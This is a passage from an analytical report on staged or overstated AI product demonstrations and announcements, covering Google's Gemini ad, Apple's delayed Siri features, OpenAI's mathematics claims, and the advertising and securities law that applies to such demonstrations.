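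- Someone prompted Gemini to reproduce the text word for word.
- Someone asked Gemini for a new description and it copied the old one.

The third explanation would fit what Google told *Fortune*. A spokesperson wrote to Ivanova that "the AI didn't hallucinate, it drew on a website that was wrong". Google didn't name the website, but the shop's own page had the same error. If Gemini had copied from that page, Google's statement would be true, but the advert would still be misleading because the owner would have received only what he already had. The first explanation fits the phrase "updated the user interface", which describes a change to a picture of a screen rather than a new answer from a model. Dupré noticed that Google had changed only the first two sentences of the 2020 text. That doesn't settle the matter either, since Gemini might have made equally small changes if asked only to remove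 the figure.

The owner, Ken McNulty, defended Gemini. In WPR's *Wisconsin Cheese Mart featured in national Super Bowl ad*, he said the figure came from another website and that he had asked Google to change the advert after hearing about the mistake. He also said Gemini could quickly write website descriptions and that any online tool needed the same fact-checking. The article doesn't mention the 2020 text, so it doesn't show whether McNulty knew his own site was the probable source.

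It remains unclear whether Gemini produced any of the text in either version of the advert. When Roth, Dupré and Android Central published their articles, Google had not answered their questions about the 2020 text. Roth's headline says Google "faked" the output, while her article says it "appears to have" done so. The evidence better supports the article's more cautious wording. Google could have cleared this up by publishing the full prompt, Gemini's answer and its date.

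### What Apple showed

Apple presented a new version of Siri at its developer conference on 10 June 2024, as part of a set of AI features called Apple Intelligence. Siri was to gain three abilities:

- **Personal context.** Siri would use information on the owner's phone, such as messages and calendar entries, to answer questions.
- **Onscreen awareness.** Siri would understand what was on the screen and act on it.
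- **Actions across apps.** A user could ask Siri to improve a photo and then to put it in a particular note.

In Apple's best-known example, a user asked Siri about their mother's flight and their lunch plans, and Siri found the details in Mail and Messages, according to MacRumors' *Siri Settlement Approved* (2026). To answer the flight question, an assistant has to work out who the user's mother is, find the right message, identify the flight in it and look up the arrival time. A mistake at any step would spoil the answer.

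Apple advertised the new Siri when it launched the iPhone 16 in September 2024. In a television commercial, the actor Bella Ramsey asks Siri for the name of a man from a café meeting a couple of months earlier, and Siri supplies it. In March 2025 Apple postponed the features, saying it expected to release them "in the coming year", and withdrew the adverts. Tsai (2026) notes in *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* that the adverts had been running for several months by then.

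### Did a working version exist?

The delay led people to ask whether Apple had filmed real software. In April 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the demonstration had surprised members of the Siri team, who had never seen the features it showed working. According to the report, the only part of the demonstration running on test phones was a coloured ribbon of light around the edge of the screen.

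In interviews in June 2025, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, and its marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, denied that the Siri demonstration was a mock-up. They said Apple had filmed real software, but it had not become reliable enough to release.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Apple could have had a prototype that handled a few prepared requests but that most of the Siri team had never seen. Outsiders can't verify either account, since The Information relied on unnamed people and Apple hasn't released the prototype or a recording of its failures. The executives also had a reason to defend the demonstration, because customers had already sued Apple over the adverts.

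Bloomberg had reported in March 2025 that a manager of the Siri team told an internal meeting that the features worked between two-thirds and 80% of the time. These figures fit the executives' account, and they also show how a demonstration can look perfect when the product isn't ready. At a success rate of two-thirds, a film crew that recorded three takes would have a 96% chance of getting at least one good one. An owner who made ten requests would have a 2% chance of getting ten good answers, or 11% if the success rate were 80%. The manager was describing the software nine months after the conference, so the version in the demonstration may have been worse.

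The dispute over whether Apple had filmed a prototype or a mock-up made no practical difference to somebody buying an iPhone 16 in the autumn of 2024, because the phone didn't have the features either way. It matters more to shareholders who accuse Apple of fraud, because they have to show what the company knew.

### "Available Now"

The National Advertising Division (NAD), which had looked into Google's Gemini video in 2024, opened its own inquiry into Apple's advertising and closed the case on 10 April 2025. Its full decision, *Apple Inc. (Apple Intelligence)* (2025), mainly concerns a web page that put the words "Available Now" above descriptions of many features. None of the features in the inquiry was ready when the iPhone 16 went on sale in September 2024.

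| Feature | When Apple released it |
|---|---|
| Image Playground, Genmoji and Image Wand, which make pictures | 11 December 2024 |
| ChatGPT within Siri and the writing tools | 11 December 2024 |
| Priority Notifications, which put urgent alerts first | 31 March 2025 |
| The three new Siri abilities | Not yet available when the case closed |

Apple argued that it had told customers about the timing. A footnote led to a small notice at the bottom of the page, which read "Some features will become available in software updates in the coming months." Apple also pointed to press releases and a technical support page. The NAD rejected this defence because the notice was neither prominent nor close to the claims, the other material was on separate pages without a link, and all of it contradicted the large heading. It recommended that Apple avoid conveying that features were available when they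 were not.

The NAD treated the Siri features differently. It found that Apple's original page had wrongly conveyed that they came with the iPhone 16. But during the inquiry, Apple added a bold notice under each feature that it was "in development" and would come with a future update. The NAD reviewed the revised page and accepted it.

One question in the National Advertising Division (NAD) inquiry was whether Apple's video, "More Personal Siri", accurately depicted Siri's performance at the time. The NAD did not examine the video on the merits because Apple promised to withdraw it permanently. Similarly, it had not ruled on Google's video after Google agreed to unlist it.

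BBB National Programs announced the decision on 22 April 2025 in *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims*. Apple said it disagreed with the findings on features now available to customers, but would follow the recommendations.

### The lawsuits

Customers began suing Apple in March 2025, soon after it announced the delay. In Landsheft v. Apple, they accused the company of selling phones by advertising AI features that did not exist. Baron (2026) reported in *Apple to pay iPhone buyers $250 million after lawsuit claims it hyped* that Apple denied wrongdoing. The two sides reached an initial agreement in December 2025, according to IBTimes UK, and the terms became public in May 2026.

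Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle a class action over the delayed Siri features. The settlement covers people in the United States who bought an iPhone 16 or iPhone 15 Pro model between 10 June 2024, the day of the demonstration, and 29 March 2025. MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action Over Delayed Siri* (2026) puts the payment at $25 per phone, or up to $95 if few people file claims. A judge gave the settlement preliminary approval on 17 July 2026, and the deadline for claims is 21 December, according to AppleInsider's *Claim your $25 in Apple's $250 million settlement over delayed Siri features* (2026).

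In November the lawyers estimated that each claim would pay at least $61, according to GadgetBond's *Apple Siri AI settlement could pay $61 per iPhone* (2026). At that rate the fund would cover at most about 4.1 million phones, and fewer after the lawyers' fees. For an $800 phone, $61 is a refund of less than 8%. No one will receive money before 2027 because the judge has set the final approval hearing for 24 February, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026).

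Apple and the customers both noted that there had been few consumer class actions on this issue, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026). The settlement doesn't show whether the demonstration was genuine, and no court has decided that question because the case never went to trial.

The shareholders' case is still open. A pension fund filed it on 25 July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Investor Sues Over App Sales Commissions, Siri AI Delay* (2025), and South Korea's National Pension Service now leads it. The January 2026 complaint alleges that Apple "barely possessed a working prototype" and used "video mock-up demonstrations of technology that did not exist", according to the summary on *Apple, Inc* by Kessler Topaz, the pension service's law firm. Federighi is one of the defendants.

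On 25 February 2026, Apple asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that there was no proof it had known in June 2024 that the two Siri features at issue would take longer than expected, as Firstpost's *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction* (2026) reported. Apple also accuses the shareholders of a "massive and unsupported leap" in blaming fraud for temporary falls in its share price, according to MacRumors' *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic Compliance* (2026). The shareholders would also have to show how much of any loss came from Siri, because their complaint covers Apple's response to a court order about its App Store as well. Kessler Topaz lists the arguments on Apple's request as complete but does not report a ruling.

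In late November 2026, MacRumors reported that a South Korean regulator was also reviewing Apple's AI advertising for the iPhone 16.

### Old text and future features

The Google advert probably showed something that didn't happen, but it was roughly accurate about what Gemini could do. A chatbot in 2025 could easily write a paragraph about smoked cheese, and McNulty said that Gemini did this kind of work for him. A shop owner who subscribed because of the advert would have got a tool that could write such text, though not necessarily with correct facts. This makes the use of old text harder to understand, since Gemini could have generated a real answer in seconds.

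Apple's footage, by contrast, was genuine if its executives are right, but buyers still didn't get the product they had seen. They needed to know that the features had no firm release date, and Apple said so prominently only after it had sold the phones for about six months. A note that the film showed a real prototype would not have helped them.

Anyone could have discovered the problem with Google's advert by searching an internet archive for the cheese description and finding the 2020 page. Apple's customers could see that the iPhone 16 lacked Siri's new abilities, but they couldn't tell whether those were a few weeks away or two years.

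Apple announced the finished assistant, now called Siri AI, in June 2026 and released it to the public with iOS 27 that September, 27 months after the first demonstration. The release supports Apple's claim that it meant to deliver the features, but is weak evidence about the 2024 prototype. In February 2026 Apple was planning to power the new Siri with Google's Gemini, so the released assistant may have had little in common with whatever Apple filmed. Siri AI runs on the iPhone 15 Pro and newer models, so people who bought a phone because of the adverts did get the features if they kept it for two years.

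## Announcements of AI results in mathematics

A trained reader can judge a mathematical proof without knowing where it came from, whereas outsiders still can't tell what Apple filmed for its 2024 Siri demonstration. A correct proof shows that a system succeeded once, but not how often it succeeds, how much people helped it, or whether somebody else had already solved the problem. OpenAI's staff got that last point wrong in October 2025.

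### From "listed as open" to "unsolved"

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of mathematical problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved. In 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about a problem marked open. Scientific American quoted him as saying "it just told me there was a reference". Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave from a university to work for OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

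Sellke accurately described the ten problems as "listed as open" in his post about the work. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote, "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". He mentioned progress on 11 others and added, "They have all been open for decades." eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes both posts.

Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". According to Fortune (2025), GPT-5 had found papers that Bloom hadn't known about, and he said "open" on the website "only means I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". Weil deleted the post. The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers had repeated the claim. Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* reported that they deleted or revised their posts and acknowledged that the model had located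 existing papers.

The outputs were real, as in Google's Gemini video, but the description made the task look harder than it was. The search was still useful. Scientific American reported that AI tools helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved in the months after October, mostly by finding forgotten papers.

OpenAI was more careful in May 2026, when it announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It published supporting remarks by outside mathematicians, including Bloom, according to *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026).

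### First Proof and "the best of a few attempts"

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians tested whether AI could solve research problems "without an expert in the loop", using questions whose answers were unpublished so that a model couldn't look them up. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) contains ten questions from their own research, each of which they had answered with a proof of about five pages or less. They posted the answers in encrypted form and released them on 13 February, about a week after the questions.

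The organizers had tried many of the questions on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, and the systems struggled with many of them. The organizers chose to give each system only one attempt per question, though they expected that they could "coax" better answers by continuing the conversation. They asked participants to share complete transcripts but set no grading scheme.

OpenAI, academic researchers and amateurs all took part in First Proof, a test of ten math questions (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten and posted the proofs on 14 February. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI wrote that at least five proofs (numbers 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had "a high chance of being correct". Several others were still under review. OpenAI had also thought its answer to question 2 was probably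 right, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

OpenAI openly acknowledged that it had obtained the proofs with "limited human supervision" and that the process was "not as clean as we would like". Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. They also asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after experts had commented, and passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style. For some questions, OpenAI presented "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment".

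The model also changed during the test because OpenAI was still training it, and each new version gave OpenAI more tries at the questions. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the model solved questions 9 and 10 first, question 6 later and question 4 two days after that.

The post doesn't say how many attempts "a few" means or which questions got them, so it is less informative than the labels on OpenAI's GPT-2 samples in 2019. The organizers had wanted complete transcripts, but OpenAI instead added an appendix of prompts that "aim to simulate our manual interactions".

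Picking the best proof is also harder than picking the best picture, and whoever does it well contributes to the solution. Suppose each attempt at a question has a 30% chance of being right. An expert who can recognize a correct proof has an 83% chance of finding one among five attempts, while a user who can't tell correct proofs from incorrect ones still has only a 30% chance of picking a correct one. OpenAI's mistake over question 2 shows that even its own researchers couldn't always recognize a correct proof. Another example is question 7, for which Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, Aletheia, produced two answers. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) classes one as valid and the other as invalid because of a "highly concealed" error.

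OpenAI's five proofs are good evidence that its model could produce such proofs with some help. They don't show whether it could do so without an expert, the question the organizers wanted to answer.

For the next round, the organizers ran every test themselves. They turned down offers to test companies' unreleased models, according to Harvard FAS. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems built by academic teams on ten new problems. Each system had up to 24 hours per run, with no human input after the start. Thirty mathematicians graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them.

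For each of seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. This is a best-of-four count, but the organizers had chosen problems that several models had failed in 30-minute trials, so it may understate how well the systems would do on ordinary questions of the same kind.

Scientific American reported that in February the companies' "opaque, internal efforts" had done far better than their public models. The second round excluded the unreleased models, so it could not show how much of that advantage came from better models and how much from human help or extra attempts.

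### Counting the failures

In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that the public evidence on AI and mathematics is subject to "severe reporting bias", because "successes are announced and failures are not". He added that announcements often leave out the number of attempts, the human help, the computing used and how much of the solution was already in the literature. In an earlier post, Tao explained that someone whose AI tool makes no progress on a problem has little incentive to report it, and that such reports seldom spread on social media.

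Tao also warned against judging a problem's difficulty by its age. The Decoder reported that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude", and that one that has been open for 50 years may never have had a serious attempt. Sometimes an older solution turns up later. In January 2026 Tao called GPT-5.2 Pro's proof of problem 281 "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. Somebody then found an earlier solution, although Tao considered the model's proof "rather different".

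Several groups have also tried to count the failures. In Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven's database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, the success rate was 1% to 2%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Another team ran an AI agent on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had translated into a computer-checkable form, and it resolved nine, or 2.5%. Some of the nine were parts or variants of a problem, so the agent unambiguously settled only four of the original problems.

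Adamczewski and Bloom wrote in *FrontierMath Erdős* that announced solutions are "a numerator without a denominator". To supply the denominator, they fixed a list of 68 conjectures that Bloom considered among the hardest and most interesting still open in August 2026. They gave each of five models one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, resolved two, and the other four models resolved none.

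GPT-6 Astra also disproved a third conjecture in that run, problem 1, which dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest open Erdős problem. Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score because the attempt cost $405, whereas a company choosing its own highlights would surely have presented it first.

The researchers then made more attempts with larger budgets and varied settings, and reported those separately. The table covers all completed attempts on the conjectures GPT-6 Astra resolved, and the repeated attempts on those it did not resolve.

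| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74: colouring networks that are almost two-colourable | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126: prime factors of sums | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1: sets whose subsets all have different sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548: trees inside networks with many links | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: how many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 |
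| 56 others | 0 of 172 | None |

The two solutions in the official score cost $218 and $247. An announcement could truthfully give those prices, but with two successes in 68 attempts at $300 each, the expected cost of a solution is about $10,000. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each of the five conjectures resolved, though even that may be modest for an important open problem.

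### What a proof checker settles

By late 2026 AI had solved major open problems, and companies were releasing proofs that a computer could check. One example concerns how many operations it takes to multiply two n-by-n matrices (grids of numbers). The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 other researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many expected the true minimum to be 2. On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page paper proving that it is exactly 9/4, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. For very large matrices, doubling n therefore multiplies the number of operations by at least about 4.8, compared with about 4 if the exponent were 2.

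OpenAI formalized the result in Lean, a language for writing proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. Another program, Comparator, then checks three things:

- The theorem is identical to the one in a trusted file.
- The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.
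- The whole proof passes when Comparator runs it through the kernel again.

The trusted file for the matrix result is short. It defines a calculation as a series of additions, subtractions and multiplications, counts each as one unit, and requires the output to equal the matrix product exactly. It also contains the claim that the lowest achievable exponent is 9/4. Someone who understands the file and trusts the checking software can accept the result without following the 111 pages.

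Checking a proof in Lean removes most of the ways selection can mislead. A proof that only looks right, like the one OpenAI mistakenly presented as correct for question 2 of First Proof, would fail the check. A proof combined from parts of several outputs is still a proof if every step checks, whereas combining outputs made the *Guardian*'s GPT-3 essay a poor sample of the model's writing. OpenAI's papers without a Lean version carry more risk. In October, OpenAI withdrew three of them, all in algebraic geometry, after a sign error was found.

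People can also check a proof by finding another proof of the same result. OpenAI published the faster multiplication method in October, before it proved that no method could do better. Rafael Pass then independently proved that the method's exponent was achievable, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gave an explicit procedure.

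A reader still has to compare the theorem in Lean with the one in the announcement. OpenAI's matrix paper allows division, while the Lean version doesn't. Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division doesn't change the exponent over infinite number systems. But the Lean proof doesn't cover the paper's more precise bound, that multiplying n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n ≥ 2.

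OpenAI brought a committee of five experts its proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that a computer can determine whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

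### Attempts, help and credit

Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show how many attempts the model made or whether a mathematician suggested the main idea. *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the matrix paper lists only "OpenAI" as its author. The October paper came from an unnamed internal model.

OpenAI disclosed more in August 2026 with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from an internal version of Astra. It wrote that the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost "roughly $2,000" at an existing model's prices. It added that people had prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and that the model had then written a Lean proof of each result. The cost figure reads as a total for all ten results, but Willison (2026) took it as a limit for each. Willison also pointed out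 that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent money on without solving them.

To judge Astra's reliability from the ten results, readers need to know how many problems it attempted. At the 3% success rate that Adamczewski and Bloom measured, a company would need to try about 330 problems to get ten solutions. At 50% it would need to try 20, and the ten Lean proofs would look the same in either case.

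A correct proof can also fail to credit the work it uses. Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI's Yang–Mills submission did not properly credit the earlier work its construction is based on. The First Proof referees had seen the same fault in June. Several solutions to one problem copied phrasing, in places line by line, from an earlier paper by the mathematician who set the problem, without citing that paper. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that a human author would have been accused of plagiarism.

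Failing to credit earlier mathematicians distorts the public's view of a model much as Weil's post did, because readers attribute those mathematicians' ideas to the model. The effect is usually smaller, since the final result is new. But readers need to know which ideas the model started with to judge how inventive it was, and Lean does not check citations.

Some mathematicians object to the announcements themselves. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, written before a Caltech event where participants would use AI to work on open problems, accuses AI companies of treating research mathematics as "an advertising opportunity". Its signatories complain that mathematicians must verify, explain and sometimes discredit the results without pay or credit. Lean does much of the verification, so that part of the complaint applies mainly to results without a formal proof. People still have to explain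 the results. Bloom wrote informal accounts of GPT-6 Astra's five solutions for the Erdős website, which he and Adamczewski called placeholders until human experts could prepare a full paper.

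## Advertising and securities law on product demonstrations

Customers can seldom check how a company made an advert, and advertising law exists partly to protect them. The leading American decision on staged demonstrations, from 1965, concerns a television commercial for shaving cream.

### Sandpaper that was really plexiglass

Colgate-Palmolive wanted to show that its Rapid Shave cream could soften even sandpaper. In three commercials, an announcer described putting the cream on "tough, dry sandpaper", and a razor immediately shaved the surface clean. The surface was plexiglass with sand on it. A razor could shave real sandpaper of that type, but only after the cream had soaked it for about 80 minutes.

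The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, found that the commercials deceived viewers in two ways. They exaggerated how fast the cream worked, and they made viewers think they had seen the test themselves. In the Supreme Court, Colgate contested only the second finding. It argued that this deception did no harm because buyers cared whether the claims about a product were true, not about "the means used to make them". An appeals court had already accepted that argument.

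The Supreme Court sided with the FTC in *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co* (1965). Chief Justice Earl Warren identified three claims in the commercials: that Rapid Shave could shave sandpaper, that somebody had run an experiment proving it, and that the viewer was watching that experiment. The third claim was false even if the first two were true, and it mattered because it gave viewers a reason beyond the company's word to believe the product worked. Warren compared the mock-up to a false testimonial, which is deceptive even if the product is good.

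The decision still allows some props. The appeals court had seen no difference between the Rapid Shave commercial and one in which mashed potato stands in for ice cream. Warren replied that a commercial could show actors happily eating the potato, because the advertiser would not be using it as evidence. If the commercial invited viewers to judge the ice cream's texture and colour for themselves, using the potato without disclosing it would be deceptive.

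Colgate's other excuse was that real sandpaper would have looked like plain coloured paper on television. Warren answered that if a company could not present a simulated demonstration truthfully on television, it should not present one there. A company also cannot blame the people who did the filming. In *Libbey-Owens-Ford Glass Company v. Federal Trade Commission*, also from 1965, an appeals court upheld an order over a car-glass advert filmed through an open window. The glassmaker protested that it had asked its agency for a fair commercial and had not known about the window, but the court held it responsible.

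### Real outputs and misdescribed inputs

Colgate's commercials used real shaving cream but substituted plexiglass for the material it was applied to, so Colgate misdescribed the input. The case closely resembles a demo in which a model's answers are real but the prompts are not the ones viewers see or hear, as in Google's Gemini video.

The model in such a demo may well be able to answer the prompts that viewers see or hear, and the company may even have tested this in private. But if the video invites viewers to judge the model with their own eyes, that ability is no defence under Warren's reasoning, because viewers have not seen the private test.

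The company's best reply would be that the video was an illustration, like the actors eating mashed potato. A clear label at the start would support that reply, and a title like "hands-on" would undermine it. The company could also argue that customers do not care how it entered the prompts. That is plausible if it only typed them, but much less so if it added hints that made the task easier. The industry inquiry into Google's video ended without settling any of these questions.

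*Colgate-Palmolive* is less useful against selective presentation. If a company generates 25 answers and shows the best one with the actual prompt, viewers see real model output. Any deception lies in what the company left out, and the law on omissions is more general.

### What makes an advert deceptive

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In a policy statement that it still applies, the FTC (1983) set out three conditions for deception:

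- There is a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.
- It is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

The FTC judges an advert by the overall impression it creates, and does not have to show that anyone was misled. If the advert is aimed at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A company can therefore leave more unsaid in a post for programmers than in a television commercial.

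The FTC explained that accurate text may not cure a false headline, because people may glance only at the headline. A seller who attracts a customer by deception may have broken the law even if the customer learns the truth before buying. A company that explains a staged video in a separate technical post therefore takes a risk, because many viewers will never open the post.

Advertisers also need evidence before they make a factual claim. The FTC reasons that such a claim implies the advertiser has grounds for it, so making one without a reasonable basis is deceptive. A company that called its model reliable based on three good outputs could break this rule even if later tests showed that the model was reliable.

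The FTC seldom acts against puffery (obvious exaggeration that ordinary people don't take seriously) or against subjective claims about taste or appearance, such as a claim that a generated picture is beautiful. A claim that a model produced the picture from the caption shown is factual. The FTC is also slower to act when a product is cheap, often bought and easy to evaluate, because sellers of such products depend on repeat customers. A chatbot that anyone can try for a few dollars fits that description better than Sora did in February 2024, when the public could only watch OpenAI's clips.

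### The FTC's cases on AI claims

On 27 February 2023, three weeks after Google published Bard's false answer about the telescope, FTC staff issued *Keep your AI claims in check*, guidance on advertising AI. The guidance suggested that generations of stories about robots and puppets coming to life had left people "primed to accept what marketers say". The law firm Cooley (2023) summarized its main message as a requirement that AI tools "work as advertised". Staff guidance explains existing law without adding to it.

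In September 2024, the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply (FTC, 2024). Three were against sellers of online shops or training who allegedly promised buyers that AI would help them earn large incomes. The fourth was against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. The fifth was against Rytr, whose writing tool could turn a few words into a customer review with specific details the user had never supplied.

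The table covers the last two of these and three later cases.

| Company | What the FTC objected to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Claims that its AI could replace a lawyer | $193,000 and a ban on such claims without evidence |
| Rytr | A tool that could generate false reviews | A ban on selling such a tool, later cancelled |
| Workado | A claim of 98% accuracy in detecting AI-written text | A ban on accuracy claims without evidence |
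| Air AI | Promises of earnings, business growth and refunds | A ban on selling business opportunities and an $18 million judgment, of which it pays $50,000 |
| Cox Media Group and two other firms | Claims that their AI listened to conversations near smart devices to target adverts | $930,000 in total |

The Workado case is the most relevant to selected samples because it concerned how often a system worked. The FTC alleged in April 2025 that independent testing had found the company's detector only 53% accurate on general text. A customer expecting two mistakes in 100 such texts would have got about 47. According to the complaint, the underlying model was suited only to academic writing, though Workado marketed it for ordinary web content. The FTC's final order, approved that August, requires the company to have reliable evidence when it makes a claim. By the formula for unselected samples,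 it would take 149 correct answers in a row to show a success rate of 98%. Breaking a final order can cost up to $53,088 per violation.

The other recent cases had less to do with what a model could produce. The FTC (2025) said that some of Air AI's customers had lost as much as $250,000. According to CFO Dive, the company settled in March 2026, and its owners could not afford most of the judgment. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) also counted Growth Cave, which had allegedly misdescribed what its "AI software" did, among the AI marketing cases since April 2025.

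The FTC (2026) made the Cox Media Group orders final in August. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims* (2026) reported that the agency also said the listening service would have been illegal even if it had worked.

In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled its Rytr order. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, the agency had to review orders that burdened AI innovation. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC also found the original case legally weak, because the complaint had not alleged that any false review was published and the tool had honest uses. The decision did not relax the rules on demonstrations. In the same document, the FTC promised to keep pursuing those who "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI", and cited DoNotPay.

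In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy on companies that secretly steer their models' answers towards ideological aims. According to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, the proposal distinguishes such steering from "hallucinations" caused by technical limitations, which generally raise less concern. The policy would therefore do little about a chatbot's unintended errors, but the ordinary rules on advertising still apply when a company prints such an error in its own advert.

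In these cases, the FTC mostly pursued explicit promises about accuracy, earnings or abilities. As the agency described them, none of the cases was based on sample outputs that a company had staged, edited or picked. A page of excellent samples contains no figure to test, so it is harder to prove false than an explicit promise such as "98 percent", which an investigator can compare with a test result.

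### Industry self-regulation

The US advertising industry also regulates itself through the National Advertising Division (NAD), which handled the inquiries into Google's Gemini video and Apple's "Available Now" page. The NAD opens a case when a competitor complains or its own staff notice an advert. The advertiser submits its evidence, and the NAD's lawyers decide whether it supports the messages a reasonable viewer would take from the advert, including implied ones. They recommend that the advertiser keep, change or drop the claim. The advertiser can appeal to a separate panel, the National Advertising Review Board.

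Taking part in an NAD review is voluntary, and the NAD cannot fine anyone or order refunds. Its main threat is that it can refer a case to the FTC if a company refuses to take part or to follow a recommendation. The FTC then decides for itself whether to act.

This system is quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit, and suits disputes over what a video implies. But an advertiser can usually avoid a ruling by permanently withdrawing the claim, so other companies don't learn whether it would have been found misleading.

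### Britain and the European Union

European law deals more directly with accurate material that misleads. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, an advert can be misleading because of its overall presentation "even if the information is factually correct". The advert must also be likely to make the average consumer take a decision, such as a purchase, that they would not have taken otherwise. The directive also prohibits leaving out important information that the consumer needs. Both rules could in principle apply to a showcase of genuine but exceptional outputs, but a regulator would still have to show that consumers thought the outputs were typical and that this affected their decisions.

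The United Kingdom has similar rules in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide, without first going to court, that a company has broken them, and to fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive advert.

Britain also has a self-regulatory body, the Advertising Standards Authority. Its code requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for factual claims before they publish them. Like the NAD, it cannot impose fines, but it can have an advert withdrawn and can refer persistent offenders to public authorities.

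### When a demonstration misleads investors

People who buy shares in an AI company may rely on its demos too. Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, covers statements that are false, or misleading because of what they omit, about facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. Anyone bringing a claim under the rule must show that the defendant knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it, which the FTC doesn't have to show in an advertising case. Private investors must also show that the deception caused their loss, which is difficult when a share price falls for several reasons, as Alphabet's did after the Bard launch.

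In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), which covers misleading statements. A company that releases an impressive clip therefore does not commit fraud merely by leaving out the number of tries. But if an executive tells investors that the clip shows how the model usually performs, knowing that it took 300 tries, the omission makes the statement a half-truth.

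The best-known prosecution involving a staged demo concerned a lorry made by Nikola. In 2018 the company released a video called "Nikola One Electric Semi Truck in Motion". The lorry could not drive under its own power, so the company had towed it up a slope and let it roll down. Nikola later pointed out that it had never said the lorry was propelling itself in the video. In 2021 the company agreed to pay $125 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission over the video and other statements. A jury convicted its founder, Trevor Milton, of fraud in 2022, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025.

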